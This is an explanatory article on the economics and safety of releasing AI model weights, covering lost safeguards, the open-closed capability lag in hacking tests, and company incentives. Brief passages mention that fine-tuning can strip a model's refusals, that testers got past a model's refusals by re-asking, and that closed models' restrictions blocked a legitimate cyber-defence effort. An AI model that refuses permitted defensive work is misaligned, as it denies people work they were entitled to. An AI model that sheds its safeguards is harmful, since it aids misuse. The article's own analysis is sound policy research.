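# Releasing AI model weights: company incentives, safety decisions and shared rules

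## What it means to release a model's weights

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a fairly small computer program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The trained weights hold what the model has learned and together determine how it behaves. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

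Some companies keep that file on their own servers and sell access to it, while others put it on the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the servers of the developer or a partner. Open-weight models have come within months of the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Several companies have switched from one policy to the other and back. Nobody can recall the weights once strangers have copied them, so publishing them is a more serious decision than most product launches, and companies, governments and researchers disagree about when it is safe.

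### What a person can do with a copy

A user of a hosted service sends text to the company's computers and gets a reply back, while a user who downloads the weights has the model itself.

The simplest thing to do with a released model is to run it. A hospital can install the model on its own machines, so patient records don't leave the building. A firm can build a product on the model knowing that the developer can't alter or retire that version. The largest models need powerful hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, while a good laptop has a few dozen gigabytes. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* considers it very unlikely that people will run Kimi K3 locally; they rent servers instead. IBM's Granite models, with 30 billion weights or fewer, fit on a company's own hardware.

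Researchers can also study how the weights produce an answer. Users can change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it better at a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A user can then combine the altered model with other models and software, and upload the result for others to alter again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main public library for such files, was hosting more than 200,000 text-generating models.

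According to RedMonk, when Hugging Face was under cyberattack, it first tried to use closed models in its defence, but their built-in restrictions blocked its requests. It then used a local copy of GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

A closed model's abilities can also spread, though more slowly, through distillation. In this process, a developer puts millions of questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model on the answers. Google makes its small Gemma models this way from its own Gemini. Since distillation needs only the outputs, a rival can attempt it through an ordinary hosted service, often in breach of the terms of use. The rival gets a different model with some of the same abilities, but not the original weights.

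### From fully closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues describe several options between secrecy and full publication, which the table below roughly summarizes. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

| Level of access, with an example | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing: the developer keeps the model to itself |
| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one particular application |
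| API access (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Build the model into their own products |
| API access with fine-tuning (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Also adapt the model, on the company's terms |
| Open weights (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download, run and change the model |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions (BLOOM) | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose |

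People often call everything in the last three rows "open source", which overstates how open most of these releases are. In software, the term means that anyone may use, study, change and share the whole thing. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, has also written one for AI that requires information about the training data along with the weights and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none met the data requirement. Meeting it is possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland released weights, data and training code together.

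The difference matters a good deal to scientists but much less to people who want to use the model, whether for good or harm. The weights are enough to use a model, but not to rebuild it or check what went into it.

Licences also vary. Alibaba released a 27-billion-weight version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and the far larger version under one that restricts commercial use. But a licence is a weak form of control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. Lawyers have also not settled whether copyright covers weights.

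### The controls a developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can use several safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from helping with harm. Suppose someone asks the model for working code to break into a hospital's network. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A second filter may block the answer. The company can also keep records, and its staff can suspend the account if they see a suspicious pattern over several weeks. If the user has found wording that gets past all of these measures, engineers can fix the weakness for every customer at once, and if the problem is bad enough they can take the model down.

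Now suppose the same person downloads the weights. The company's filters are separate programs that stay on its servers. A developer can publish filters alongside the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes them as very valuable to include, but a user can trivially switch them off. The developer never receives the user's requests, so it can't monitor them, and it has no account to suspend.

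The developer also loses the ability to update copies that others have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works, and people who liked the flaw have no reason to switch. Finally, the developer can't fully withdraw the model. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete it from their sites, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. A determined one will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere, quite possibly in another country and in modified form.

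Releasing a model's weights releases whatever training put into them, including the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. People can deliberately remove that tendency by fine-tuning the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken it by accident.

Attackers still get past closed models' safeguards at a high rate, but the company finds out at least some of the time and can then respond.

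### Why the choice is one-way

A company can publish model weights it first withheld, but it can't recall them once others have saved copies. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing fears of spam and offensive output, and published the weights nine months later. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed the following year, and Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026 after years of publishing its Llama models. These decisions covered only the new models, and people who had saved the GPT-2 or Llama weights kept their copies.

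A company that delays releasing a model's weights loses time and perhaps customers, but it can still decide either way later. Once it publishes the weights, it can't reverse the decision. If somebody invents a technique in 2028 for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, it will work on weights published in 2026, and the developer will have no way to respond. A test on release day can't cover techniques that don't exist yet. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that developers have to set their margin of safety differently for open models.

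Someone could still steal the weights of a closed model, and would presumably use them without doing any safety testing. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

Most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Moonshot AI leads with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai publishes the GLM series, and Alibaba publishes Qwen. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also lists DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash among the capable ones. The French company Mistral publishes open-weight models too. There were few American contenders for much of the year, but there are now more. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo with open weights and compared it with open models that included Meta's Muse Spark Open, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling 2 Small from the start-up Thinking Machines (Amazon, 2026). OpenAI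 and Google publish smaller models and keep their best ones closed. Companies have different commercial reasons for these choices.

The distance between open models and the frontier is often expressed in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Ergo was 175 days behind at release. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by December 3. The method leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the real lag behind the best closed models may well be longer. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

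These averages hide large differences between tests. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Amazon reports a score of 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 71.3 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. On a private set of very long tasks from Amazon's own business, Kimi scored 13.1 and Opus 5.5 scored 60.1. Amazon designed the second test, and its own model, Ergo, ranks first among the open models on it, which is a reason to be wary of that ranking. But Ergo scored only 20.5, and Amazon had no motive to exaggerate how far its own model trails the closed ones.

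### The lag in hacking ability

An average also can't show how soon a particular dangerous skill becomes available to everyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

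The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those meant for specialists with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

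The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, which a model has to break into on its own from start to finish. One range involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as the weaker evidence because it had few ranges, they had no active defenders, and it is hard to tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill or couldn't keep a long task going. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results don't extend to biology or any other field.

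The open models were much cheaper to run, which a gap measured in months doesn't show. At advertised rates, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro 28 cents. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so actual costs may vary. Still, an attacker who can make 40 attempts for the price of one may be willing to use a model that is months behind.

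Open models can also be only a short time behind closed ones and still be much less capable, if the best closed models have just improved sharply. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had ever recorded, and by July open models had caught up only with their predecessors. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The Decoder reported that when the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

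AISI had said in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the April jump. By October GLM-5.3 was close. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. They put the lag at six to seven months, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest range. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, five months before Kimi's weights became public. AISI judges that the gap has "broadly held" while the level of hacking ability that anyone can download has risen.

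## What a company gains by releasing weights

A company that publishes the weights of an expensive model gives it to everyone for free, including its rivals. It usually expects to make money on something else, or has investors or a government willing to cover the cost for a while. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said at a conference in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," according to RedMonk, though Amazon has since released Ergo with open weights. RedMonk considers open weights a tactic rather than a business model.

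### Selling what goes with the model

A complement is a product that people want more of when another product gets cheaper. Computing is a complement to AI models, because every model needs chips to run. Suppose a bank has $10 million a year for an AI assistant. If a developer charges $6 million for the use of its model, the bank has $4 million left for computing. If a free model of the same quality appears, the bank can spend up to $10 million on computing and give the assistant to more of its staff. So a company that sells computing has a reason to make models cheap, even if it has to build them itself. People in the software business call this commoditizing the complement.

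Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is the clearest example of a company that gains by releasing weights. It can sell more whenever more people build and run AI, whoever made the model. For the same reason, it publishes training data and methods, which a company that made its money from its models would probably keep secret. Bryan Catanzaro, who helps lead the 500 or more technical staff working on Nvidia's open Nemotron models, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, that Nvidia publishes them as a business decision and not out of charity. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that leading Japanese companies and research institutions were building specialized models on Nemotron, and that it was launching a national AI computing project with Japan's government.

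Nvidia could recover the cost of its models even if they increased its sales only slightly. It reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion that August. In the previous quarter, it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products. At that rate, a 1% increase in quarterly sales would leave about $720 million after those costs, which is in the range of what a leading model costs to train.

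It is unclear how much Nvidia spends on open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that a securities filing revealed plans to spend $26 billion on them over five years, and that executives had confirmed the plans to WIRED. Nvidia's filing for the quarter to October 2025 gives $26 billion as the total of its multi-year agreements to rent cloud computing, which it expected to use for research and development and for its own cloud service. The passage doesn't mention open models, so if the reported figure came from there, it isn't a budget for them. By mid-2026 the rental agreements had grown to $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

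The first reason Catanzaro gave for building Nemotron was to help Nvidia decide which kinds of calculation its next chips should speed up. Customers such as Meta keep much of the relevant knowledge to themselves, so Nvidia trains large models to find out. It could learn the same things without publishing the models, so this doesn't explain why it releases them. But it does make publishing cheap, because Nvidia would have paid for much of the training anyway.

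Nvidia doesn't get this benefit if people run the free models on another company's chips. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia warns investors that open-source AI on competitors' platforms "could reduce demand for our products and services". The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek had trained a model entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and other reports that DeepSeek still used Nvidia's.

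Alibaba uses the same tactic to sell cloud computing. Companies that use Qwen need somewhere to run it, and Alibaba's cloud offers it ready to use, with support. But hosting is much easier to copy than chips. Another cloud company can host the same weights and undercut Alibaba, having paid nothing for the training. This competition may explain Alibaba's restrictive licence for the largest Qwen 3.8-Max and the tighter terms that Moonshot attached to Kimi K3. RedMonk suggests that the uncertain economics of open models could explain such changes. Chinese developers also tend to wait 10 to 14 days after announcing a model before they publish the weights, and RedMonk thinks that companies' reasons for such delays are now mostly commercial.

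Mistral and IBM sell large organizations help with the open models they release. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) notes that suppliers of closed models can offer contractual assurances that open alternatives may lack, which is one reason buyers stay with closed models. A developer that installs its own open model for a customer and takes responsibility for it can charge for that assurance. Consultants can offer something similar, though they know the model less well.

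According to *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), Leisten (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a company should give a model away only if services such as hosting and enterprise partnerships are profitable enough and the applications that outsiders build on the free model increase demand for those services. Otherwise, the company should keep the model closed and sell access to it.

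A start-up with no chips, cloud or sales force of its own therefore gains little this way. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) expect tight control over complementary assets to concentrate the AI market among a few companies, and suggest that open AI may depend on a "rogue" technology giant that chooses openness. Habibi (2025) predicts that owners with a middling share of the applications that can use such models are the most likely to publish them. Unsurprisingly, Nvidia and Microsoft, which sell chips and cloud computing, led an industry call for open-weight models in July 2026 (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*).

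### Cheaper inputs for a company that doesn't sell models

When Meta began publishing its Llama models, it made its money from advertising and wanted AI mainly for use in its own products. On an earnings call in February 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that publishing the models improves them and that other open models would be available anyway (Meta, 2024). Meta also had data and product features that rivals couldn't get by downloading Llama, so he thought it gave up little by sharing the models.

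If an outside engineer finds a way to run Llama with half the computing power, Meta can use the method across its own services, where the savings may be worth far more than any licence fee. VentureBeat's *Inside Meta's AI strategy* quotes Zuckerberg making this point about efficiency and computing costs. Meta's advertisers ultimately pay for the training, and everyone who runs the model shares the benefit.

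Free models also take sales from companies that depend on selling access to their own. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models, compares Meta with Nvidia. He thinks both are commoditizing their complements, but that Nvidia wants many companies to learn to build models, while Meta would flood the market with its own. He expects that if Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth would slow severely.

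Meta still earned some income from Llama. It had said that selling access to models wasn't its business, but a court filing unsealed in March 2025 showed that it took a share of the revenue of companies that hosted Llama, according to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*. The filing didn't name the companies that paid, and the article doesn't give the amounts.

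Zuckerberg's remark that other open models would exist anyway is only a partial argument for releasing Llama. If good free models will exist regardless, Meta loses little by publishing its own, but it could also use somebody else's and save the cost of training. To justify that cost, Meta had to gain something from people using its model in particular. The argument also weakens once a company wants to charge for its models, and Meta later kept Muse Spark closed.

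### Becoming the standard

Meta released the weights of its Llama models partly in the hope that they would become the industry standard. If most outside developers build their tools for Llama, Meta can usually use a new tool without rewriting it. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) describe the same advantage more critically in *Open (for Business)*. They argue that large companies use openness to set the direction of development and benefit from outsiders' free labour, while strengthening their hold on the market.

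A standard is only valuable if people find it hard to leave, and the evidence on this is mixed. Lambert notes that many companies still use systems they built on Llama 3, even though much more capable models have appeared. A company that has fine-tuned a model and tested it in its own software has good reason to keep using it, but does not need to pay Meta.

Other users switch easily. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many models. In a 2026 snapshot of its traffic, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the volume he could classify as open or closed. DeepSeek led the open models early on, then lost ground to MiniMax and Kimi, and later releases from Xiaomi's MiMo, Qwen, Tencent and DeepSeek itself changed the order again. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch, so its traffic probably exaggerates how fast the whole market moves. Still, a company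 that pays to develop a new model in the hope of setting the standard may lead for only a few months.

### Latecomers and state support

Customers have little reason to pay a newcomer for a slightly worse closed model when they can buy a better one from a company they know, and they may not want to send their data to an unfamiliar firm abroad. If the newcomer publishes the weights, customers can test the model on their own machines and keep using it even if the firm goes bankrupt. The newcomer loses little in licence fees, because few people would have paid them.

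DeepSeek was little known when it released the weights of a strong model in December 2024. According to RedMonk, Nvidia's market value briefly fell by more than half a trillion dollars 33 days later. The release brought DeepSeek attention that it would have struggled to buy with advertising, though investors were also reacting to how little computing it seemed to need. DeepSeek also runs a paid service for its models, so some people who hear about the free weights become customers.

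Until those customers arrive, the companies need other sources of money. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, RedMonk points to venture investors, who are betting on what the companies may be worth later, and to the Chinese government, which treats open models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030. The government subsidizes Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through an $8 billion national fund for the AI industry. That is a lot for a young company but not for the whole industry, since Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in a single quarter. The subsidy lets the companies charge less than their costs for as long as the government thinks the results are worth the money. In return, the state gets a domestic industry whose models people use abroad.

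Releasing weights to enter the market also becomes less worthwhile as a newcomer's models improve. Once a model is nearly as good as the best closed ones, customers would pay for it, so giving it away means losing much more revenue.

### Outside knowledge and recruitment

A developer that publishes a model can learn from others who use and study it, but can also lose knowledge to them. Economists call both effects knowledge spillovers. Lerner and Tirole (2002) studied the equivalent in open-source software, where users can adapt a program to their own needs and fix its faults. The operating system Linux became a serious competitor to Windows with such help. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send in the correction, and everyone gets it in the next version.

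Nobody can repair a model's weights in quite that way. Jamison and Yu describe a slower route, in which outsiders publish fine-tuning methods, training examples and reports of failures, and the owner uses them to train the next model. Major generations come about six to nine months apart. In the best cases, according to Lambert, outsiders also improve the data and training code, which they can do only if the company has published those too.

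When more people use a model, its developer learns more and can improve it, which attracts more use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this cycle a data flywheel. But a developer that releases weights can't monitor downloaded copies, so it learns only from what people choose to publish and from customers of its own hosted service. A closed developer also learns from its hosted service, which usually has far more customers. Rivals can also read whatever outsiders publish about an open model. The paper finds that openness makes a model easier to adapt but may strengthen competing developers, who can then invest less themselves.

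The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Meta told investors that openness helped it hire the best researchers, because they want to work on open systems that many people will use. Researchers do care about having their work known, and they can show a published model to a future employer. But the claim comes from Meta, and the advantage disappears if competing employers also publish or pay more. The Decoder also reported departures from Alibaba's Qwen team, even though it is one of the most open in the industry.

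### An attempt to measure the gains

Most of this evidence is companies' own accounts of their motives. Jamison and Yu instead tried to work out the gains by looking at how companies behave.

Their theory has two stages. An owner such as Meta decides how open to make a model, on a scale that goes up to 1. Application developers then choose which model to build on, considering its quality, its openness and what it costs to run. Openness can pay the owner now, by attracting developers who bring in revenue, and it can pay later, because the owner learns from those developers and makes a better next model. It also has a cost, since rivals find an open model easier to imitate. Jamison and Yu assume that each owner stops at the point where a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in:

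cost of a little more openness = short-run gain + long-run gain

Jamison and Yu's data cover 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model each month, and had complete figures for 475 model-months. They also matched 62 pairs of successive models to see whether a larger following came before a better successor. They measured quality with an index of test results, scaled from 0 to 1. They measured openness as the average of six scores, for weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and ease of running the model.

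The main terms of the fitted adoption equation are these:

log of relative adoption = 11.111 × quality + 6.453 × openness − 14.923 × quality × openness

Relative adoption is the model's share of developers divided by the share who chose none of the models. The full equation also accounts for price, the previous month's following, the type of model, the owner and the date. At a given quality, the effect of openness is 6.453 − 14.923 × quality, so it falls as quality rises. Raising one of the six marks from 0 to 1, for example by replacing a non-commercial licence with a standard open-source one, adds one-sixth to the openness score. The last column shows how that would change relative adoption.

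| Quality of the model | Effect of openness | Relative adoption after one mark rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.169 (median) | +3.9 | up about 93% |
| 0.43 | 0 | no change |
| 0.575 (highest in the data) | −2.1 | down about 30% |

A typical model gains many developers by being more open, while the best models appear to lose them. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models need so much computing that few people can run them at home or in the office, which makes openness less useful. That could explain why openness would have little effect on the best models, but it doesn't seem to explain why a more open licence would drive developers away.

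In the 62 pairs, 100 more developers were associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of the next model. The average model had only about 24 developers, so the typical gain would be about 0.012, compared with an average quality of 0.25. The estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The correlation may also arise because whatever makes a company successful both attracts developers and improves its next model.

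Jamison and Yu's main finding is that short-run gains cover less than half of what openness costs. They conclude that owners must expect to recover the rest from better future models and the customers those models attract.

The owners differ in how much each adopter seems to bring in immediately. Qwen's estimate is 0.622, the only one Jamison and Yu can distinguish from zero, which fits a company with a cloud business ready to serve new users. Meta's estimate is 0.069 and Mistral's is 0.031. DeepSeek's is 0.379, but the plausible range runs from −0.19 to 1.70, so DeepSeek may earn nothing in the short run or much more than Qwen. Mistral's low estimate is odd for a company that sells enterprise services, unless most of its paying customers don't post modified models on Hugging Face.

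### How far to trust the estimate

The cost of openness is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has observed it. Jamison and Yu first assumed that each adopter brings in 2.5 units of revenue, and left out the long-run gain. They then found the cost at which the companies' actual choices were closest to the most profitable ones. Holding that cost fixed, they added the long-run gain and estimated the revenue per adopter from the data. The estimate was 0.03, about one-eightieth of what they had assumed.

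This is a serious problem for the claim about "less than half". If an adopter brings in 0.03, then the cost Jamison and Yu calculated from 2.5 is wrong, and so is any comparison with it. They tried putting the new figure back in and repeating the process until the assumed and recovered figures agreed, but the calculation was unstable. When they started from 1 and from 5, the recovered figure was again far below the assumed one. They are reassured that the long-run gain was necessary in every version, but the repeated mismatch could equally mean that the method can't measure the cost.

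The two kinds of gain are also difficult to separate. Both depend on how many developers a little more openness attracts, and the long-run gain is mainly that number multiplied by the quality of the next model. Jamison and Yu concede in an appendix that the two are "mechanically close", but argue that the quality of future models varies enough to tell them apart. They recovered the right answers almost exactly from simulated data, but they had set the cost themselves, and the simulated companies followed the theory's assumptions.

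Above all, the long-run gain is the payoff that owners must have expected for their openness to make sense, and nobody has measured it in money. A company that published a model to hire researchers, please a government or hurt a competitor would look, in these data, like one investing in its next model. The theory also can't explain why companies published models above 0.43 in quality, because more openness means fewer developers in that range and both gains become negative.

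The measure of adoption is also a problem. In the same equation, the effect of quality on adoption is 11.111 − 14.923 × openness, which is about −1.8 at the median openness of 0.867. The negative effect probably reflects model size rather than a preference for worse models. Jamison and Yu count people who build on a model, who favour small models because these are cheap to fine-tune, and their adoption equation doesn't control for size. The count also misses some customers who bring in revenue, such as a bank that rents a large Qwen model from Alibaba's cloud.

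The openness score has a few small errors (the marks listed for Mistral-Large-2411 average 0.33, but the table gives 0.416). A larger limitation is that every model in the data has full marks for publishing its weights, so the study only compares open-weight models that have better or worse licences and documentation. It can't show how a company would have fared with a closed model. Jamison and Yu acknowledge that they leave out competition from closed models.

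The study's result also doesn't count against Leisten's argument about services, because the researchers assume that openness doesn't directly affect how much a company earns from services per adopter. That assumption removes one way an open model could pay for itself quickly. Nvidia isn't in the data, and its gain would come from chip sales, which a count of developers on Hugging Face can't measure. The study does support the more modest claim that a company with little to sell alongside its model probably needs to believe in a distant payoff and needs someone to fund it until then.

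## What makes a company stop releasing weights

As a company's models approach the frontier, it loses more sales by releasing their weights. Rivals have more reason to resell the models, criminals could do more with them, and each one costs more to train. The benefits of releasing weights may not grow as fast, so a company can have good reasons to release one model's weights and withhold its successor's.

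### Lost revenue

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which four substantial suppliers sell access to closed models, and a much more crowded one for open models, where the price is close to zero and only the most successful models get any use. A publisher of open models that reaches the frontier could switch to selling access to a closed model. Customers pay well for that access because the best closed models continue to do valuable tasks that open models can't yet do.

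A company that releases a model's weights gets neither money nor data when someone runs a downloaded copy. Meta's prices give some idea of what it gives up. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026 with closed weights, charging by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, customers who let Meta train on their requests and the model's answers paid $0.10 per million tokens sent and $0.20 per million received. Other customers paid 12.5 and 21.25 times as much, or $1.25 and $4.25. Meta was willing to give up more than 90% of the price to get the data.

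Publishers also lose sales to rival hosts, and some try to recover part of the money through their licences. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) explains that Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate a separate agreement. Other prominent publishers use similar terms to claim a share of what hosts earn. But no court has tested Meta's licence, and Lambert expects many users to ignore it, whereas keeping the weights private is much easier to enforce.

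Lambert also thinks weights matter less than they used to. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Lambert told the policy writer Dean Ball that even an outstanding two-trillion-weight model would be little use to people who lacked the tools and skill to build a working system around it. He put the computing bill at about $100,000 a day. If he is right, a company could publish its weights and still sell the finished product. This would protect it from losing ordinary customers, but not from large cloud companies that already have the hardware and engineers.

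### Training costs and investors

In the same conversation, Lambert disputed the common argument that Meta should commoditize its complements by giving models away. He said that nobody had ever done this with "something that costs a trillion dollars to make", and that Apple could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a strategy but has chosen not to.

Nvidia's accounts show how much the cost matters, even for a company that gains a lot from free models. At its mid-2026 sales and margin, Nvidia would have about $289 billion a year left after direct costs. The sales increase it would need to pay for its free models is therefore:

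required rise in yearly sales = yearly cost of the models ÷ $289 billion

| Yearly cost of the free models | Required rise in Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 3.5% |
| $100 billion | 35% |
| $1 trillion | 346% |

Free models could plausibly raise chip sales by a few percent, but it is hard to believe that they would more than quadruple them.

A trillion dollars is far more than any single model costs today. Lambert seems to have meant the industry's spending on data centres, which also run paid services. A company that releases weights also doesn't have to match the leaders' spending. Lambert guessed that the three leading American companies spend about ten times as much as the Chinese laboratories, and he was puzzled that the American models weren't further ahead. In February 2026 he thought the best open models would most likely stay six to nine months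 behind. A company content to follow at that distance can afford to give models away for much longer than one trying to lead, so the cost argument is strong against free models at the frontier but much weaker against those slightly behind it.

Higher costs also make investors more eager for a return. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. According to Fortune (2026), Meta turned away from open models after that deal. The timing is consistent with pressure to earn the money back but doesn't prove that this pressure caused the change. Smaller developers may run out of money. Lambert told Ball he had expected a year in which many open-model projects died because they were "too expensive and too similar".

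### Legal exposure and fear of misuse

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. But a model that poses systemic risk has to meet all the requirements, whatever its licence (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), so a company can save some legal work by releasing the weights of its less capable models, but not of its most capable ones.

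Liability rules may discourage companies from releasing weights more directly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open models, lists California, New York and three other states that have tried to make developers liable, or more liable, when third parties misuse or modify their models. Many of these rules exempt models below a cost or computing threshold, so a developer can suddenly face a large legal risk when it crosses one. A closed developer can defend itself by showing that it monitored users and suspended offenders, which an open developer can't do. The commentary treats this as an unfair disadvantage, but closed developers do have more control over how their models are used, and a court could reasonably take that into account.

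Companies also know less about the dangers of a frontier model, because nobody has used anything like it before. They can learn a lot about misuse by waiting. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved its open model gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Waiting also reduces the revenue a company loses by publishing the weights, since by then its most demanding customers are paying for a better model.

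### How a lead over open models affects publication

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tested whether companies become less willing to publish as their models pull ahead. He took 86 models from a Stanford University database that had scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing earns 25 out of 100. For each one, he calculated its lead over the best open model available when it came out. He then fitted an equation of this form:

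chance of publication = constant + β × (model's score − best open model's score) + other factors

The estimate of β was between −0.010 and −0.011, so a model 10 points ahead of the best open alternative was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to have public weights than one level with it. Once Habibi accounted for the lead, the model's score itself made no measurable difference. Companies in his data seem to have withheld a model's weights because it was better than the free alternatives, rather than because it was good in absolute terms.

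For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other organizations. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit companies, which puts them about level with the non-profits. Habibi's explanation is that these three companies have many products that benefit when outsiders improve a model.

In one theory, the owner of a new model can publish it immediately or keep it closed for longer and sell access. If its lead over free models is small, customers can use those instead, so the owner loses little by publishing and gains outside help. If the lead is large, the sales are worth more than the help, so the owner keeps the model closed.

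Habibi also looked for evidence of that help. He followed about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub over 21 weeks around the release of the first Llama model in February 2023. He compared them with about 4,800 programmers from projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity dropped in the week of the release, then rose and stayed higher. It had already been rising somewhat, and 2023 was a busy year for the whole field, so Habibi is cautious about crediting Llama with the increase.

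The result about leads is also only a correlation. The 86 models came from far fewer developers, so the habits of a few companies count many times, and Habibi didn't adjust his margins of error for this. His equations explain only 31% to 37% of the variation in what developers published. The paper appeared in January 2025, before most of the Chinese releases that now lead the open market. Still, Meta's later decisions fit the pattern quite well.

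### Meta's change of course

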